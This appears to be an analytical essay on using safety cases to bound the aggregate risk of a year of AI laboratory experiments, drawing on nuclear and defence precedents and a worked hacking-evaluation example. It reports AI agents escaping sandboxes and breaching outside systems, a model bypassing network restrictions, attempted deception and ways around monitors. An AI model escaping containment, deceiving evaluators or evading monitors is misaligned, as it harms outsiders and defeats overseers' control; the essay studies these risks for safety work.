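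Rules are much quicker to check, though, and leave less room for clever argument. Nobody can review a hundred-page safety case before each of a thousand evaluations. A laboratory could use one safety case to show that any run within certain rules is safe enough, then have its staff check each run against those rules, as reactor staff do with samples. Feakins and colleagues object to turning AI safety cases into hard standards, because a case should change as the evidence does. The laboratory would have to update its rules for individual runs as the case changed.

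### British nuclear, offshore and defence practice

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Other industries followed, often after accidents exposed the limits of their rules. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted safety cases for its aircraft, ships and weapons, and many AI papers use the ministry's definition of a safety case.

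The best-known failure of a safety case also comes from British defence. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

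Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the government, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009) that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and that the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented its part as finished with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how many it had left in those states. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

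The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it looked. The hot pipe dated from about 1969, but a system that made it more dangerous was added in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. So the aircraft had flown with all three for only about 17 years. An AI laboratory with 100,000 runs and no known accident could make the same mistake if its models and tools had changed during those runs.

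Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms what its authors already believed. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft would write and use. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming the conclusion.

### What a series adds

A safety case for a single test can describe that test exactly, but a case for a year of tests has to cover some that nobody has designed yet, so the laboratory must define them by their properties. For example, the case might cover hacking evaluations of one named model, run between January and December in a particular version of the sandbox, with at most 200 agents at a time and 2,000 runs in total. Run 2,001 would then need a new case or an extension, even if it were identical to the earlier runs.

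The laboratory also has to state how much of the aggregate risk limit the work covered by the safety case uses. Otherwise each team's case could be sound and the total risk could still exceed the limit. Feakins and colleagues recommend the hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions meant to control them, which engineers keep for as long as a system is in use. A laboratory could keep a similar log of its risk budget, with an entry for every safety case and every group of runs.

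Some changes should void a safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a released model that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for a set amount of further training relative to the pre-training run. Once the developer has used up these buffers, it must prepare a new case. For experiments, the laboratory would have to set similar limits on changes to sandboxes, monitors and the number of agents.

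A fixed review date is also necessary, because a laboratory may not notice a gradual change. But some discoveries require a review before that date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Only OpenAI's knowledge of the model had changed that day, but according to Help Net Security, the company then extended a monitoring requirement from training and evaluation to all use of Astra with tools.

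### Approval in stages

Nuclear regulators rarely approve a reactor in one decision. In the traditional American procedure, a company first needs a construction permit, based on a preliminary safety analysis, and later an operating licence, based on a final one. A British operator holds a single site licence with 36 standard conditions. Under these conditions, the regulator can require its consent before the operator starts a new stage of commissioning, such as loading the first fuel. The operator must also control modifications and review its safety case, normally every ten years.

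An AI laboratory could seek approval for 20 runs, then 200, then 2,000. Twenty runs without an accident are weak statistical evidence, since they rule out only accident rates above about 14% per run at 95% confidence. The early stages are more useful for checking assumptions in the safety case, such as whether the monitor records every connection and whether agents can find one another. A laboratory may replace its model several times a year, so reviewing the safety case every ten years would be far too infrequent.

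### Deciding which changes need approval

The American rule 10 CFR 50.59 has the title "Changes, tests and experiments". It lets a reactor operator modify its equipment or procedures, or run an experiment that its safety analysis doesn't describe, without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first. The operator needs approval if the change would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. They cover

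- more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the analysis already includes
- an accident of a new type, or a malfunction with a new result
- going beyond or altering a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- departing from the method of analysis that the operator used to show the reactor was safe.

The operator has to write down why a change meets none of the criteria, and send the commission a summary at least every two years.

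Similar criteria would sort many changes at an AI laboratory, as in these invented examples.

| Change during the year | Can the laboratory decide alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It removes an address from the list that agents may contact | Usually | The change only tightens a barrier |
| It runs 2,000 agents at once instead of 200 | No | Agents might cooperate in ways the case didn't consider |
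| It tests a more capable model | No | The old evidence on capability no longer applies |
| It estimates the accident rate with a more favourable statistical method | No | The estimate would fall without any change in safety |

The last row follows the reactor rule's criterion on methods. Without such a criterion, a laboratory about to exceed its risk budget could look for a calculation that gave a lower figure.

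Minimal changes can still add up. Under NEI 96-07, the industry guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed in 2000, an increase in a calculated radiation dose is minimal if it uses no more than a tenth of the remaining gap to the regulatory limit. Successive minimal increases can never close the gap, but seven of the maximum size would use more than half of the original gap. An AI laboratory should compare each change with the original case as well as the latest version, or it may not notice the total change.

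The reactor rule also depends on work that nobody has done for AI. The operator compares each change with a safety analysis that the commission has already accepted, and inspectors can examine the operator's reasoning. If an AI laboratory writes the original case and judges every change itself, without outside inspection, the same procedure gives outsiders much less reason for confidence.

### An example: a year of hacking evaluations

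Suppose a laboratory sets a limit of 1% a year on the total chance that its experiments cause at least $10 million of damage to outsiders. It allots half of this to hacking evaluations and keeps the rest for training runs and a reserve. It plans 1,800 evaluations of an old model and 200 of a much more capable new one. The top claim of its safety case is that these 2,000 runs together have at most a 0.5% chance of causing such damage.

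The laboratory splits this into four claims, each covering a different way the harm could happen (all the numbers are invented).

| Claim | Chance of the harm in the year | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the old model can't do this much damage, even with an open connection | 0.02% | Tests with the best available tools | Someone may find better tools |
| Safeguards: the new model will almost never do it while the sandbox and monitor work as designed | 0.01% | Attempts to break out, staged escapes, replays of past incidents | Real agents may use methods that nobody tested |
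| Malfunction: staff will nearly always find a faulty setup before the new model causes the harm | 0.1% | Connection checks before each run, shutdown drills, records of past faults | One fault may disable several protections |
| Remaining risk: everything else is unlikely to cause the harm | 0.2% | Outside review and a search for missing hazards | Nobody can measure it |
| Total | 0.33% | | |

By the union bound, the total holds however the four are related. It leaves 0.17 percentage points of the allowance unused.

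The capability figure is a 1% chance that the assessors have misjudged the old model, multiplied by a 2% chance that the 1,800 runs would then cause the harm. The 1% is a judgement about the assessors as much as about the model, so they need to try hard to prove themselves wrong. The claim should expire when the tools change.

For the safeguards claim, the laboratory multiplies four probabilities. In each run of the new model, the chance that an agent tries to get out is 1 in 20, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 1 in 500. Staff fail to stop 1 in 20 escapes in time, and 1 in 10 of those does $10 million of damage. The product is 1 in 2 million per run, or 0.01% for 200 runs.

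OpenAI has published evidence of the kind the third step would need. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company ran recorded activity from July's Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September's incident, the system flagged a model's connection to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

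The September result is the better evidence because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July and could prepare for the attack it had already seen. But even if both tests were fair and independent, two detections out of two would rule out only a miss rate above 78% with 95% confidence. To support a miss rate below 1 in 20, the laboratory would have to stage 59 varied escapes and catch every one in time. It would also have to look for ways around the monitor, like the one METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI.

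The malfunction figure assumes a 5% chance that some runs of the new model take place with an open connection, a 10% chance that staff don't notice in time, and a 20% chance of the stated harm if they don't. A fast shutdown would help with the second. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. It built this control into the system that runs its models, so it doesn't depend on each research team's own shutdown mechanism. This removes one possible fault, but someone still has to notice that something is wrong and give the order.

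If half of the faults that open the connection also disable the monitor, the chance that staff don't notice rises from 10% to 55%. The malfunction risk then becomes 0.55%, which alone exceeds the whole allowance. Checking whether the two protections share a settings file could therefore matter more than any further test of the model.

The last claim covers hazards that nobody listed and the chance that the argument is wrong. Few assessors would have listed the deception that an agent attempted in the British institute's tests. The 0.2% assigned to this claim is a judgement. Someone who thought it should be 1% would reject the whole case, and no test could settle the disagreement. Leaving the claim out would reduce the estimated total to 0.13% without making the runs safer.

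The case also needs a confidence level. If the laboratory has 95% confidence in each of the four figures, the union bound guarantees only 80% confidence that all four are right. To have 95% confidence in all four, the laboratory would need 98.75% confidence in each. A method such as conservative Bayesian inference could help it combine test results with judgement, but only for the claims that tests can address.

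Suppose that an even more capable model replaces the new one halfway through the year. The first half of the runs has used 0.065%, half of the 0.13%. The 0.2% deduction for remaining risk still counts in full, because the laboratory can't know that the first case had no flaw. That leaves 0.235%. If the replacement needs a completely new argument with its own 0.2% deduction, only 0.035% is left for the remaining runs, about half of the 0.065% they would otherwise have used. The laboratory would have to run fewer tests or contain them better. It could justify a smaller second deduction if most of the old argument still applied, because only the new parts could contain new mistakes.

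### What AI researchers have proposed

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a numerical objective, under which a risk is unacceptable if a system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They then use tests of the system's dangerous abilities to argue that it isn't capable enough to cause such an event. They offer the sketch only as an illustration. The objective applies to one released system, and 100 systems that each just met it could carry a combined risk of nearly 1 in 100,000 a year. The threshold is also so low that the chance of a mistake in the argument would probably account for most of the total risk.

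Buhl and colleagues mention that developers could use safety cases to decide whether to start a training run, but most of their examples concern release. Anthropic included training more directly in safety case sketches it published in 2024, writing that a safety case should ideally support "a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying an AI system". It described the sketches as outlines of arguments and left detailed quantitative assessments to a full safety case.

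Feakins and colleagues argue that the literature on AI safety cases adopted the name, notation and prestige of safety cases but left out much of the practice. In safety engineering, engineers start the case during design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI papers mostly justify a finished model at release. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

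They also leave out the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British safety law, a company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the laboratory in the example could reduce its malfunction risk from 0.1% to 0.02% with a check costing $20,000 a year. If a malfunction would cause exactly $10 million of damage, the check would prevent $8,000 of expected damage. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost two and a half times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate. The laboratory would then have to add the check even though it was already within its aggregate limit.

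They criticize proposals for a separate pre-training safety case because decisions at different stages affect one another. This criticism is harder to apply to experiments than their others, because the harm that an agent does during a test needs its own limit, whatever happens to the model later. A shared hazard log would let a laboratory keep the limits separate while tracking how the stages affect one another. For example, if evaluators found that a model had learned to hide its actions, they would record this in the log, and the people planning the next training run would reconsider their own safety case.

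Feakins and colleagues' example of a better safety case starts from the goal that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. It addresses deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, with controls before, during and after release. It includes no probability for either danger and no count of experiments. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods in safety engineering to work poorly for AI, though they consider qualitative arguments legitimate. Such arguments can reveal that a laboratory has neglected a hazard, but not how much of its risk budget it has used.

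### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models bypassed its network restrictions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

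Under the technical guidelines, as the Indian Express describes them, developers should clean up training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, track whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that would block the run if crossed. They should store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. They should also have models from the run try to break out of the research systems, after analysing the safety of that exercise. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

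Several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading another model's work. This would help with a shared cause of failure that is easy to overlook, since one bad grader could affect many later runs.

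By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment. Alignment matters more once employees can give the model access to more systems. A safety case for research would therefore be poor evidence that internal use is safe, even for the same model.

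These accounts of OpenAI's two documents describe no limit on the probability of harm, for one run or for a series. The November figures cover how quickly the company can stop a run and how long it paused training. The September guidelines come closest to a numerical acceptance rule with their blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests, but those thresholds apply to a proxy for danger. A developer could write an honest safety case for each of 50 training runs under these guidelines and still not know the total risk it had accepted.

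In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice, but doubts that it would make an adequate case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that OpenAI's approach of listing the residual risks could miss those that nobody thought of. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. A laboratory would then have more precursors to learn from, and could discover that it had underestimated how often agents try to escape.

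### Objections to safety cases

Someone who has to argue that an experiment is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has made the related criticism that AI safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and he argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

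Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has described paper safety instead. This answer is only partly convincing, because the Nimrod's safety case came from the same tradition they recommend. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective and such evidence is hard to produce when accidents are rare.

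A more practical reply is to assign someone to attack the case. OpenAI's September guidelines include written dissents, in which staff imagine before a run that it has gone wrong and explain why. In an early AI paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. An opposing argument could still help a reviewer despite that history, and the Nimrod's reviewers plainly needed one.

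A second difficulty is that the developer, who writes the safety case, knows the system best but also gains most from approval. In a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. The managers who hold a veto under OpenAI's guidelines all work for the company. Buhl and colleagues would have the developer write the case, for its expertise, and an independent third party review it. The Vanguard USA reports that the American guidance of October 2026 also recommends independent auditors for containment and monitoring.

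OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms. Apollo Research will examine four claims:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert oversight
- strong tests don't bring out such behaviour
- models haven't attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These could all be parts of a safety case, but none of them covers an obedient model running in a faulty setup, which is how Anthropic's models broke into outside systems.

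Another assessor, Transluce, will see safety case documentation during a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors have much less access than employees do, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The Nimrod had an independent adviser too, so a reviewer's name on a safety case gives little assurance unless the reviewer had the time and information to find a serious mistake.

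Even a perfect review can't settle whether a risk is acceptable, and AI has no agreed standard for acceptable risk. Carmakers have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, but Feakins and colleagues find no equivalent for frontier AI and suggest developing industry standards for particular hazards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. In the meantime, a developer can partly address the objection by publishing its aggregate risk limit before the series begins, so that reviewers know what the safety case must prove. But the developer would still have chosen how much risk other people should bear.

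OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the levels or what role governments would play.
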